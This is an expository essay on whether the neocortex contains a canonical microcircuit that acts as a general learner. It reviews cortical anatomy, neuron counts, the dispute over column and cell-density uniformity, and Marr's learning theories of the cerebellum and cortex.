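# The canonical cortical microcircuit and the case for a general learner in the brain

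## The neocortex, its parts and the claims to be tested

The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, visible as the wrinkled grey surface of the human brain. People depend on it for detailed sight, speech, planned movement and much of their thinking. Different patches of it do very different jobs, yet they look surprisingly alike under a microscope. Since the 1970s, some neuroscientists have proposed from this likeness that every patch contains a canonical microcircuit, a standard pattern of connections among cortical cells and layers. Some also claim that this circuit does one general-purpose job, and that intelligence comes from a general learner, a system that acquires skills in many unrelated domains with one learning method and little built-in knowledge of each.

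That is a large conclusion to draw from similarities between slices of tissue. Judging it requires some knowledge of anatomy and a precise statement of the conclusion.

### The sheet and its cells

Reptiles have a simple cortex in the pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain. The many-layered neocortex first appears in mammals, according to Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. It takes up 20 to 48 percent of the brain in small species such as shrews, mice and platypuses, 75 to 84 percent in humans, depending on the study, and 70 to 73 percent in chimpanzees. The human neocortex is a thin sheet, with an average thickness of 2.5 millimetres and a range from 1 to 4.5, according to *The irreplaceable role of sleep in building long-term memories*.

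Anatomists divide the sheet in two directions. Along the surface they mark out cortical areas, patches that differ in their cells, connections and function. Primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, receives signals that began in the eyes. Primary auditory cortex (A1), at the side, does the same for the ears, and motor cortex, nearer the top, sends out commands for movement. Through the depth of the sheet anatomists count six layers, numbered from the surface inward. (Many also group the cells into vertical columns, whose size and boundaries remain in dispute.)

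The six-layered cortex is an idealisation that nearly everybody uses, as Douglas and Martin (2004) concede in *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex*, a review that argues for a common circuit. In motor cortex, for instance, a distinct layer 4 is hard or impossible to see, and anatomists call such cortex agranular. Throughout the neocortex, layer 1 is unusual because it contains few cell bodies and consists mostly of incoming fibres and the topmost branches of cells in deeper layers.

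Those cells are mostly pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons, which increase the firing of their targets and carry most of the cortex's output. A pyramidal cell receives signals on its dendrites. One long dendrite extends towards the cortical surface, and shorter ones, which make up about 90 percent of the total dendritic length, spread around the cell body. The cell sends its output along a single fibre, the axon, to other cells at junctions called synapses. The other major class, the inhibitory interneurons, connect locally, release the chemical GABA and reduce the firing of their targets. Douglas and Martin describe excitatory cells as forming the long-distance framework and inhibitory cells as shaping the activity within it.

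The proportions of pyramidal neurons and interneurons are less settled than textbooks suggest. *Neuroinflammation and Prefrontal Cortical Microcircuits* puts excitatory pyramidal neurons at 80 to 90 percent of the total. But *Of mice and men* reports that interneurons make up 30 percent of neurons in human cortex and only 12 percent in mouse cortex, so the usual figure may fit mice better than people.

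Pyramidal cells and interneurons both have subdivisions, which comparisons between areas rely on. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, sort pyramidal cells largely by where their axons go. Intratelencephalic (IT) cells project only within the forebrain, pyramidal tract (PT) cells reach structures below it, and corticothalamic (CT) cells project to the thalamus. They sort interneurons by marker molecules. Pvalb cells act on the bodies and nearby dendrites of pyramidal cells, while Sst cells act on the far dendrites, where Lamp5 cells compete with them. VIP cells mostly inhibit other inhibitory cells, which lets pyramidal cells fire.

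### The usual route of a signal

Most sensory input reaches the cortex through the thalamus, a paired structure deep in the forebrain that also exchanges signals with every part of the cortex. Signals from the eye travel to the thalamus and then to layer 4 of V1. Cells in layer 4 excite pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, which excite layer 5, which excites layer 6, which projects back to layer 4. Layers 2 and 3 also send output to other cortical areas, layer 5 to structures below the cortex, and layer 6 back to the thalamus.

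Charles Gilbert and Torsten Wiesel worked out this loop in cat V1. According to Douglas and Martin, Gilbert and Wiesel filled single neurons with an enzyme that made the whole axon visible, and assumed that each axon contacts cells whose bodies lie in the layer where it ends. This assumption is not strictly right, because a cell's dendrites can reach into layers far from its body. Douglas and Martin still thought in 2004 that nobody had matched this work in any other area. However, they found many of the same connections in monkey auditory and motor cortex, and the same basic pattern in the whisker area of rodent cortex.

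Almost everyone who draws the route adds that it is too simple. The version in *Expanding connectomics to the laminar level* leaves out all connections between cortical areas, which are numerous and run in both directions. Granier and colleagues also list connections within an area that depart from the route: strong direct connections from layer 4 to layer 5, others from layer 5 back up to layers 2 and 3, and thalamic fibres that drive layer 5 without passing through layer 4. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* simulates a circuit in which thalamic fibres project mainly to layer 5. The model reproduces several features of real recordings, but the paper acknowledges that it may understate how selectively the thalamus targets layer 4. Layer 4 is therefore a main entry point for thalamic input, but clearly not the only one.

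Another weakness is that the standard diagram of the canonical microcircuit, which dates from 1989 and later revisions, comes from cat V1. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, a paper on the philosophy of the field, describes the circuit's repetition across areas and species as an assumption.

### The rest of the brain, and where the neurons are

A learner confined to the neocortex would have to work alongside several other structures. The cerebellum sits under the back of the hemispheres and is best known for its role in balance, coordination and learning movements, though many researchers now think it also contributes to thought and emotion. The basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep inside the hemispheres, help select actions. The hippocampus, curled along the inner side of the temporal lobe, is needed to form new memories of events. The hypothalamus, a small region beneath the thalamus,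 regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones. The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord and maintains breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness.

For decades textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons, but nobody could trace the source of that number. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues published the first direct count for a whole human brain in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (2009). They dissolved brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained, stirred the nuclei into an even suspension, counted them in small samples, and used an antibody to tell neurons from other cells. Four male brains had an average of 86 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009) broke the total down by region in *The Human Brain in Numbers*. Andrade-Moraes, Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues (2013) later applied the same method to the brains of five elderly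 women without dementia in *Cell number changes in Alzheimer’s disease relate to dementia*.

| Neurons | Herculano-Houzel, four men | Andrade-Moraes and colleagues, five women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 67 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion (19%) | 12.7 billion (19%) |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion (80%) | about 54 billion (80%) |
| Everything else | about 1 billion | about 0.9 billion |

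Estimates of the total number of neurons in the human brain are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, a mathematician's critique, points out that a sample of four brains narrows the male average only to between 73 and 99 billion, and that the same calculation puts the female average between 61 and 73 billion, so the two ranges barely meet. Nobody has explained this gap between the sexes. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the figure but recommends using it with caution. Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, also replied. According to the blog essay *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he granted that no two brains have the same count but still defended rough estimates. Estimates for the cortex also vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies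 with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individuals within each study differed by 100 percent or more.

The proportions vary much less between estimates. The cortex has 19 percent of the brain's neurons in both direct counts. Herculano-Houzel quotes older, higher estimates of 21 to 26 billion neurons in the cortex and 101 billion in the cerebellum, which also give the cortex about a fifth. Yet the cortex makes up about 82 percent of the brain's mass, counting the white matter beneath it. Its share of neurons is also low in other mammals. In 15 of the 18 mammals in Herculano-Houzel's comparison, it was between 13 and 28 percent.

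*Small but Mighty* asks why the cerebellum has received so little attention when it contains more than half the brain's neurons. *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area* (Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the unfolded cerebellum also has a surface area comparable to that of the neocortex. These are good reasons not to ignore the cerebellum, but a count of neurons does not show what they do, and most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny granule cells. Likewise, the size of the neocortex does not by itself show how important it is.

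### Four claims that are easy to run together

The case for a general learner in the cortex contains four separate claims.

- Same structure: all neocortical areas share the same basic layers, cell classes and connections. This is cortical uniformity.
- Same computation: all areas do the same thing to their inputs to produce their outputs.
- Same learning rule: in all areas, activity and other signals change the strength of synapses in the same way.
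- General ability: the whole works as a general learner.

Writers who refer to a common cortical algorithm may mean that areas of the cortex share a computation, a learning rule or both, and this ambiguity is one reason the debate is confused.

Areas of cortex with the same structure may still compute different things. Suppose two identical chips are installed in a thermostat and a hearing aid. An engineer who examined them under a microscope would find no difference and would learn very little about what either one does, because that depends on the program in memory and the inputs from outside. In the cortex, synaptic strengths correspond to the program. They can differ from area to area, as can inputs, and most wiring diagrams leave them out.

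At a low enough level, the two chips do compute the same thing, since each fetches an instruction, carries it out and fetches the next. So anyone who claims that all cortical areas share a common computation needs to say at what level of description. The claim that every area adds up weighted inputs is probably right, but it would be right of almost any nervous tissue, whereas an experiment could refute the claim that every area predicts its own input.

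Both chips could run the same program, such as a junk mail filter. On the first chip, the factory has permanently fixed the filter's settings. On the second, they change slightly whenever the user moves a message out of the junk folder. When sold, the two filters sort every message alike, so they perform the same computation, but only the second learns. The same learning rule can also produce different computations, as when one training program is fed photographs on one chip and recorded speech on another. A researcher could therefore find one learning rule and many computations throughout the cortex, or one computation and many learning rules.

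Finally, even if every chip learns by the same rule, that rule may not achieve much. A junk-mail filter can improve for years without learning to play chess. What a rule can achieve depends on the size of the network, the data, and inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it sees any data. It also depends on outside help. If an engineer chooses every chip's inputs and goals, the engineer is partly responsible for the range of things the system can do. In an animal, the genome and structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem would play that role.

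Arguments often infer computation directly from structure. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* describes how the near-universal six-layer plan led to the hypothesis that one circuit is the fundamental unit of computation. Granier and colleagues likewise write, with fair caution, that repeated components and connections suggest a single algorithmic motif. In their own modelling scheme, though, the modeller specifies separately how each type of connection passes signals and how it learns, so one could replace the learning function without changing the wiring diagram.

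Douglas and Martin themselves raise the possibility that the similarities between areas are incidental, and that experience adapts each area's circuit to its own task. Their answer to whether general lessons can still be drawn is "an unequivocal yes". But they also offer a reason for layering that doesn't depend on a shared computation. Layers limit which neurons can meet and let them connect with little wiring, and Douglas and Martin think this alone may explain why brains use cortex-like sheets so much. If so, areas could look alike because they face the same packing problem, even if they compute different things.

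The claims also require different evidence. To test for a shared structure, researchers stain and count cells, measure which genes the cells express and trace their connections, preferably using the same method in many areas. Similarity is a matter of degree, so researchers have to decide how much variation still counts as the same structure. A shared computation is harder to show. It requires recordings of activity and a model that predicts them in both V1 and motor cortex better than models made for one area do. A pattern of electrical activity across layers that recurs in every area is more direct evidence about function than stained tissue is, but two areas could share a rhythm and still do different things with their signals.

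The direct test of the learning rule is to control the firing of the cells on both sides of a synapse, along with the chemical signals around it, and measure how the synapse's strength changes, in one area after another. Indirect evidence comes from experiments that send an area a kind of input it does not normally receive, and from people who lose a sense early in life. An area that takes on new work evidently does not depend on a single kind of input, but this does not show what rule it uses to adapt.

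General ability is judged from behaviour, including how many unrelated skills an animal can learn, how much it can do before any experience, which abilities survive when the neocortex is damaged or missing, and how well birds manage with a pallium that is organised differently. This evidence is partly independent of the anatomy, because a brain could learn a very wide range of skills by combining several different circuits. Differences between cortical areas would therefore not by themselves refute a general learner.

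## Columns, cell counts and the idea of a uniform cortex, from 1957

The idea that one unit repeats across the neocortex began with recordings from cats. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, lowered fine electrodes into the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin, joints and muscles. He noted what made each neuron fire. Some cells responded to touch on the skin, others to movement of a joint or to pressure on deeper tissue. Each cell had a receptive field, the part of the body where a stimulus could excite it.

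In 1957 Mountcastle proposed that the somatic sensory cortex consists of vertical columns, each responding to one type of stimulus from one part of the body. He later summarised the evidence in *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex* (Mountcastle, 1988). An electrode moved straight down from the surface recorded cells in successive layers that responded best to the same kind of stimulus at nearly the same place on the body. An electrode moved sideways passed through blocks of similar cells, 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres across, then abruptly reached cells with different properties. According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Mountcastle already knew when he made the proposal that stained sections show vertical bands of cells but no borders where the responses change.

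David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found columns in the visual cortex. Many cells in cat V1 respond best to a line or edge at a particular angle, and an electrode that goes straight down passes cells that respond best to the same angle. In macaque V1 they also found alternating bands of cells dominated by the left eye or the right. A hypercolumn is a larger block, repeated across V1, that contains a full set of angles for both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel concluded in 1977 that the monkey has the same basic units throughout the part of V1 that serves both eyes, with more of them for the parts of the visual field that it sees in most detail. Their work on vision won them a Nobel Prize in 1981. In his acceptance speech, Hubel called Mountcastle's discovery the most important contribution to understanding the cortex since Ramón y Cajal, the founder of modern neuroanatomy.

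### What Mountcastle proposed in 1978

By then Mountcastle had extended the idea from single areas to the whole neocortex. In a 1978 essay, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he suggested that the "processing function" of modules is "qualitatively similar" throughout the neocortex. He added that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory ...". On this view, motor cortex controls movement because of where its inputs come from and where its outputs go. Working out the local circuit in any one area would therefore reveal a great deal about all the others.

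Mountcastle distinguished his proposal from the psychologist Karl Lashley's older doctrine of equipotentiality, which held that one part of the cortex can take over the work of another. Mountcastle's proposal does not require this. If connections determine what an area does, and adult connections are mostly fixed, an area can be built like its neighbours and still be unable to replace them.

The entrepreneur and brain theorist Jeff Hawkins reported in 2004 that Mountcastle had concluded there was "a common algorithm" across all cortical areas. Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle wrote only of a similar processing function. The objection is correct about the wording, but the two claims are closer than they sound. Mountcastle expected findings about one local circuit to apply everywhere, which makes sense only if the circuits do something in common, though he didn't say what.

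Mountcastle's later writing supports the cautious reading. In 1988 he still held that the modules within any one major brain structure have similar internal wiring and process signals in similar ways. But he admitted that nobody could define precisely the operation performed in any small area of neocortex, and he listed as an open question whether operations differ between modules in different areas. He did not even know whether the four neighbouring strips of primary somatosensory cortex, which receive different mixtures of signals from skin, joints and muscles, process them in qualitatively different ways. In the 1978 passage he had proposed a shared kind of processing as a hypothesis, without specifying what it was, and had made no claim about a shared learning rule.

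### Counting neurons from the surface to the white matter

The best-known anatomical support for Mountcastle's proposal came from Oxford. J. J. Sloper had earlier used an electron microscope to count the cells in a narrow strip through the full depth of monkey motor cortex, and in another through somatosensory cortex. The counts matched, although the two areas differ markedly in thickness. In *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) investigated how far the match extended.

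They used brains from mice, rats, cats, macaque monkeys and two 26-year-old men who had died in accidents. They fixed the tissue in formalin, embedded it in wax, cut it into sections 25 micrometres thick and stained these with thionine, a dye that makes cell bodies visible. Through a high-power lens, they counted every neuron with a distinct nucleus and nucleolus (the small dark body inside the nucleus) in a strip 30 micrometres wide, from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter. They chose that width partly because it was about the size of the narrowest functional columns then known. Two people counted independently, each covering 20 strips per area in each of three macaques. For each of the other species, they used two brains, with ten strips per area in each.

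| Average neurons per strip | Motor | Somatosensory | Frontal | Temporal | Parietal | V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 109.2 | 111.9 | 110.8 | 110.5 | 104.7 | 112.2 |
| Rat | 108.2 | 107.0 | 104.3 | 107.7 | 105.2 | 107.8 |
| Cat | 103.9 | 106.6 | 108.0 | 113.8 | 110.6 | 109.8 |
| Macaque | 110.2 | 109.4 | 112.0 | 109.8 | 114.6 | 267.9 |
| Human | 102.3 | 103.7 | 103.3 | 107.7 | 104.1 | 258.9 |

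Outside primate V1, all 28 averages lie between 102 and 115. Rockel and colleagues found no significant difference between species or between the five areas other than V1, although there was a hint of a difference among the six cat areas. Human cortex is thicker than mouse cortex, but its cells are further apart, and in these strips the two effects cancelled almost exactly.

V1 in primates was an exception, with about 2.5 times the usual count. The count was similarly high in galagos, marmosets, squirrel monkeys, baboons and a chimpanzee, at 268 to 279 neurons per strip. The tree shrew, a small relative of the primates, was in between. The part of its V1 that serves only one eye had about 110 neurons per strip, while the part that serves both had 193. This suggested that the higher count was linked to combining signals from two eyes, but cats also combine them and have ordinary counts in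 V1. Rockel and colleagues left the exception unexplained, and thought that other highly specialised areas, such as the auditory cortex of bats, might also be exceptions.

Two incidents during the counting show how much such numbers depend on tissue preparation. In one macaque, the count for V1 was about 170 instead of 270. The team then discovered that those sections were 15 micrometres thick, not 25. Sections that thin should give about 162, so the result supported the accuracy of the counting. In the other incident, human V1 at first gave a count well below that of other primates. The team suspected that many small cells had taken up too little dye and stained the sections again, more deeply. The count rose almost to the usual primate level, while neighbouring visual areas stayed at about 110, so the new stain had not simply raised every count. This incident is less reassuring than the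 first, however, because the team rechecked the sections in response to a low count.

To compare these results with other studies, one has to convert them to neurons beneath each square millimetre of cortical surface. A strip covers 30 × 25 = 750 square micrometres, or 0.00075 square millimetres, so 110 neurons per strip is equivalent to about 147,000 per square millimetre, and the 268 in macaque V1 to about 357,000.

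Those figures are for processed tissue, which shrinks. Rockel and colleagues measured the shrinkage in one further human brain by placing needles in the fresh cortex at known distances and measuring the sections afterwards. Lengths had shrunk by 18 percent. A square of fresh cortex one millimetre on each side therefore shrinks to 0.82 millimetres on each side, an area of about 0.67 square millimetres. It still contains the same cells, so the count per square millimetre of fresh cortex is 147,000 × 0.67, or roughly 99,000. For V1 it is about 240,000. An 18 percent shrinkage in length thus makes the uncorrected density 49 percent too high. The correction doesn't affect comparisons between areas as long as they all shrink alike, but it matters a great deal when comparing these figures with those from tissue prepared in another way.

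Besides the constant cell count, the authors noted that the proportions of pyramidal and other cells, and the general pattern of local wiring, looked similar in the areas that anatomists had examined. They concluded that the visible differences between areas mostly reflect the strength of their various connections. Areas with a heavy input from the thalamus and few connections to other cortex, such as V1, have densely packed small cells and layers that are hard to tell apart. Motor cortex has large pyramidal cells because it sends fibres widely. In line with Mountcastle's position, they suggested that the form of processing might be essentially similar everywhere, with differences in function coming from differences in connections. They called it conjectural whether their strip of 110 cells was itself a working unit.

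### The dispute over the counts

The constant let anyone who knew the area of a cortex estimate its number of neurons, and it let theorists of evolution treat a bigger cortex as more copies of the same module laid side by side. In 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the number of neurons under a square millimetre varied about threefold among nine species of primate and the tree shrew. They used the dissolving method behind the previous section's whole-brain totals to find the number of neurons in a whole piece of cortex, then divided that number by the surface area.

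The most extreme case came later, in *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). It reports an average of 10,752 neurons per square millimetre in one adult male African elephant, compared with 80,064 in humans and 122,998 in squirrel monkeys. Elephant cortex is about as thick as human cortex, so the difference from humans comes from density. A milligram of elephant grey matter contains 3,661 neurons, against 21,450 in people. One elephant is a small sample, but an older study by H. Haug found about 15,000 neurons per square millimetre in the same species.

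In between, Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, had repeated the Oxford experiments with modern stereology, a set of sampling rules that gives every cell in a volume of tissue the same chance of being counted. Stereology removes the bias that can arise in plain counts of thin sections because the knife cuts some cells in two. Carlo and Stevens confirmed the original result across five areas and five species. They also found that the number of glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, does depend on cortical thickness, as expected if thicker cortex has more volume to fill with the same number of neurons.

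A careful replication can confirm a number that other careful counts contradict partly because of the choice of animals. Mice, rats, cats, macaques and humans may have similar counts without being typical of mammals. Whatever those five species show, the number is not constant across mammals, because the elephant's count is about a ninth of the shrinkage-corrected figure of 99,000. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite further departures among insectivores, whales and dolphins.

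Most of the apparent disagreement between the human counts comes from how the tissue was prepared. The Oxford counts outside V1 average 104 neurons per strip, or about 139,000 per square millimetre as published. Correcting for shrinkage lowers this to about 93,000, about a sixth above the 80,064 found in dissolved tissue. The comparison is rough because the dissolved tissue had also been through a fixative.

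Both sides have counted neurons in mouse cortex, and neither species nor shrinkage can explain why their results differ. For *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013) cut one hemisphere from each of four mice into thick slices, used an atlas to dissect these into 18 areas, then dissolved each area separately and counted its neurons. The number of neurons per square millimetre varied 4.5-fold, from about 25,000 in orbital cortex, at the front of the brain, to 111,000 in the somatosensory area for the limbs and trunk. The Oxford team's six areas did not include orbital cortex, but the two studies' results also differ in the areas they roughly share.

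| Mouse area | Rockel and colleagues, neurons per strip | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, neurons per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | 109.2 | 66,598 |
| Somatosensory | 111.9 | 83,689 (face), 111,319 (limbs and trunk) |
| Frontal | 110.8 | 42,013 |
| Parietal | 104.7 | 59,653 |
| V1 | 112.2 | 90,650 |

The first column of counts varies by 7 percent and the second by a factor of more than two and a half. Each method has a weakness that could explain the difference. The Oxford team sampled a few narrow strips, at sites where the cut ran cleanly at right angles to the surface, and treated each group of strips as typical of its area. If counts vary within an area, or if the sites that allow such a cut are atypical, the averages will be misleading. A replication that samples in the same way could repeat the error even if its counts are accurate.

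The dissolving method avoids this by taking in the whole area, but it depends on accurate boundaries and surface areas. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos took the surface areas from the atlas rather than measuring the pieces they dissolved. Their slicing also lost between a quarter and a third of the cells in each hemisphere, and they corrected for this by multiplying every area's cell count in a given mouse by the same factor, between 1.32 and 1.48. If some areas lost more than others, the corrected counts would show differences that weren't in the brain. Losses alone are unlikely to explain the whole spread, though. For frontal cortex to have matched the limb area, it would have had to lose over 60 percent of its cells while the limb area lost none. Assigning pieces to the wrong side of a border could add to the error.

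The claim of a single number for all mammals is therefore wrong, and primate V1 was an exception from the start. Researchers still dispute whether the number is constant across the other areas of a mouse or macaque cortex, but the evidence leans against it. In addition to the mouse study, two other groups counted neurons across whole primate cortices and found them packed more densely towards the back than the front.

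### Whether the column is a unit

While anatomists argued over the cells in a column, others asked whether columns do anything. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams collected these doubts in a 2005 review whose subtitle calls the cortical column "a structure without a function". *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (January 2026), by the philosopher Philipp Haueis and the neuroscientist Daniel Margulies, sorts the objections into three problems that better methods have not resolved in seven decades.

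Nobody has yet found the column borders whose absence troubled Mountcastle in the 1950s. In 1978 he responded by proposing the minicolumn, a vertical string of cells much narrower than a column. He thought it was set apart because its cells connect more strongly up and down than sideways. Later tracing of individual axons in cat V1 contradicted this, because 90 percent of the synapses were with neurons more than 100 micrometres away from the minicolumn.

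Many areas also have responses that do not line up in columns. Primary auditory cortex contains several maps of sound features, but these are often confined to particular layers, so the preferences recorded by an electrode can change as it goes straight down. In MT, a visual area concerned with motion, cells that detect depth lie in irregular patches scattered over the map of movement directions.

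The most damaging evidence comes from comparing animals. Rats and squirrels have cells in V1 that are highly selective for the angle of a line, but they lack orientation columns. Layer 4 of the whisker area in some rodents contains barrels, visible clusters of cells that each correspond to a whisker. Cats, raccoons and beavers have whiskers but no barrels, while guinea pigs have barrels but do not sweep their whiskers to explore as rats do. Columns vary even within a species. About 30 percent of the squirrel monkeys examined had no bands for the left and right eye, and others had them in only part of V1, yet their vision was intact. Rockel and colleagues had already noticed that V1 has the same number of neurons per strip in squirrel monkeys and macaques, although nobody had then managed to stain such bands in squirrel monkeys.

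Defenders of the column have some good replies. Mountcastle argued in 1988 that physiologists had documented columns in sensory, motor and association areas, in many species and in awake, behaving monkeys. He also described the column as dynamic, defined partly by the signals that arrive and partly by what the local cells do with them, in a balance that varies greatly between regions. A column defined this way need not have a boundary that is visible under a stain. Failing to find a function for columns also doesn't prove that they lack one. In *Confusing cortical columns*, a 2008 commentary, the developmental neurobiologist Pasko Rakic took a middle position. He wrote that nobody had ever doubted that the neocortex is columnar, but that the structures called columns differ dramatically in size, cell composition, wiring and function.

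These replies support the claim that many areas have columns, but not the claim that made the column important, which was that it is the standard part from which every area is made. If a column's edges depend on the input, its width on the property measured and its presence on the individual monkey, a count of columns has no definite meaning. For this reason, *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* concludes that the concept meets the conditions for retirement from the search for a building block, though it remains useful for other work, such as testing new imaging methods.

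Horton and Adams think the search for a repeating unit is a mistake, and that understanding the cortex will take a "painstaking description" of the circuits particular to each area. Others want to continue the search with a different candidate, the canonical microcircuit, which doesn't require boundaries between units.

The objections to columns do little to weaken the idea of a common computation. Rat V1 detects the angles of lines even though cells tuned to different angles are mixed together, which suggests that this detection doesn't require columns. Grouping similar cells may only save wiring, or result from the way the cortex grows. If so, two areas could perform the same operation even if only one of them had columns, and finding columns in both would be poor evidence that they do.

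### What equal counts could show

If Rockel and colleagues were right about every area except primate V1, the most natural explanation would be developmental. Neocortical neurons arise in a layer of dividing cells deep in the embryonic brain and migrate outwards, and each small patch of that layer supplies the cells for a narrow cylinder of cortex above it. If every patch produced about the same number of neurons, every cylinder would end up with about the same count, whatever its cells later did. Equal counts would then be evidence that these areas are built in the same way.

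Equal cell counts would also limit how areas can differ. Rockel and colleagues pointed out that if every pyramidal cell sends an axon into the white matter, and pyramidal cells make up the same share of neurons everywhere, each square millimetre of cortex has the same number of outgoing fibres. An area that sends more of them to other cortical areas would then have to send fewer to the thalamus or the brainstem. Equal counts would also rule out the explanation that areas do different jobs because some have more neurons under each patch of surface.

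None of this evidence shows what the cortex computes. A count of 110 neurons doesn't distinguish between them or include their synapses, and a single pyramidal cell has thousands. Rockel and colleagues acknowledged that areas with identical totals could differ in how their cells branch and in which layers fibres end.

Unequal cell counts are also weak evidence that cortical areas perform different operations. Macaque V1 has about two and a half times as many neurons per strip as neighbouring areas, which could mean that it performs a different operation or that it performs the same one on a finer image. The elephant's sparsely populated cortex is just as ambiguous, because a network can follow the same procedure with many units or few.

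## Separate learning circuits in the cerebellum, hippocampus and basal ganglia, from 1969

In the late 1960s David Marr, a young mathematician at Cambridge, took the wiring that anatomists had described in one part of the brain and worked out what a network wired like that could learn. This was a more direct way to study how a circuit learns than counting its cells. Between 1969 and 1971 he published theories of the cerebellum, the neocortex and the hippocampus, and he gave each structure a different job.

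If Marr was broadly right, the neocortex is one of several learning systems in the brain. People who place general intelligence in the neocortex often treat the other structures as specialised. This can mean either that a circuit deals with only one subject, such as movement, or that it deals with any subject but learns in only one way.

### Marr's three theories

The three theories describe one family of networks, as Willshaw, Dayan and Morris (2015) explain in *Memory, modelling and Marr*. An input layer connects more or less at random to a middle layer, which connects to an output layer, and some of the synapses change with experience. Marr called the middle-layer cells codon cells because each responds to a small combination of inputs.

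In the cerebellum, codon cells make similar inputs less alike, so an output cell can respond to one and ignore another. In the neocortex, they detect features that many inputs share, and an output cell comes to represent a whole category. The hippocampal network stores single events and recovers a whole event from a fragment. Similar networks could therefore do quite different things with modest changes in wiring and cell numbers, which weakens the case for inferring a shared computation from a shared structure.

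Marr's neocortex paper of 1970 nevertheless began from that inference. He noted that the neocortex learns many kinds of tasks although "its structure is strikingly uniform", and he wondered whether it relied on only a few methods. *The search of “canonical” explanations for the cerebral cortex* (Plebe, 2018) treats the paper as the first attempt at a canonical model. In Marr's theory, the cortex sorts events into classes. Poodles, for instance, share many features, and an animal that detects some of them can usually expect the rest. Marr assumed that such clusters are common in the world and that cortical cells find them without a teacher. He then assigned parts of the calculation to known cell types. The firing of a pyramidal cell, for example, represented the probability that an event belonged to some class, given which codon cells were active.

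Plebe judges this theory incorrect and the attempt to deduce cortical wiring from abstract laws hopeless. Anatomists knew too little in 1970, and Marr admitted that many different circuits could do the same job. He also could not simulate his network. Sejnowski (1991) wrote in *David Marr* that nobody could assess the model until someone simulated it. David Willshaw and others did so in the 1990s, after specifying the learning rules that Marr had left vague, but the model never became a working theory of the cortex.

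It is unclear what Marr thought of his neocortex theory, which was much less successful than his cerebellum theory. In 1975 he told Sejnowski that he was prouder of the neocortex paper than of his other early work. In a book review the same year, he accused other theorists of looking for general theories before tackling particular problems, and suggested that biological information processing might have no general theory with predictive power. By then he had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study vision.

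### How the cerebellum learns

Signals enter the cerebellum by two routes. One is the mossy fibres, which carry broad information about the body, the senses and, especially in people, the neocortex. They excite the granule cells, which make up most of the cerebellum's neurons. Each granule cell receives input from only four or five mossy fibres, according to *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (Diedrichsen and McDougle, 2026). The granule cell's axon, called a parallel fibre, runs past a row of Purkinje cells, which provide the only output of the cerebellum's outer sheet. A human Purkinje cell receives about a million parallel-fibre synapses.

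The other route to each Purkinje cell is usually a single climbing fibre, which comes from a brainstem nucleus called the inferior olive and wraps around the cell's dendrites. The fibre fires at most about three times a second, but each impulse has a powerful effect on the cell.

In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, Marr (1969) proposed a purpose for the cerebellum's many granule cells. Suppose two situations each activate L mossy fibres and have W of them in common. A granule cell that fires only when R particular fibres are active together will respond in both situations only if all R are among the shared fibres. The two situations therefore share roughly (W/L)^R of their active granule cells. If R is 4, a 50 percent overlap in mossy fibres becomes an overlap of about 6 percent in granule cells, and a 90 percent overlap becomes about 66 percent. Researchers call this reduction in overlap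 pattern separation. Granule cells are so small and tightly packed that direct tests came only recently. Diedrichsen and McDougle report that one early test was negative, while later recordings found the sparse, mixed activity that the theory requires.

A Purkinje cell then has to learn which patterns matter. Marr proposed that when a parallel fibre is active at about the same time as the climbing fibre, the parallel fibre's synapse onto their shared Purkinje cell strengthens. He suggested that the climbing fibre carries an instruction for a small piece of movement. After enough rehearsal, the situation alone would set off the movement. James Albus, an engineer at NASA, reached a similar theory independently. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, Albus (1971) compared the cerebellum to the Perceptron, an early artificial network that learns to classify patterns by adjusting its connections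 after mistakes. But he argued that the synapses must mostly weaken for learning to be stable.

In the early 1980s the physiologist Masao Ito and colleagues found the weakening that Albus had predicted. A common modern way to write the rule is:

Δw = −η × p × (c − c₀)

Here Δw is the change in the strength of one parallel-fibre synapse, p is that fibre's activity, c is the climbing fibre's activity, c₀ is its usual rate, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The synapses of active parallel fibres weaken when the climbing fibre fires more than usual and strengthen when it fires less. Silent parallel fibres have p = 0, so their synapses don't change. On the classic account, climbing fibres fire when a movement goes wrong, so c − c₀ measures error, and learning stops when there are no more errors.

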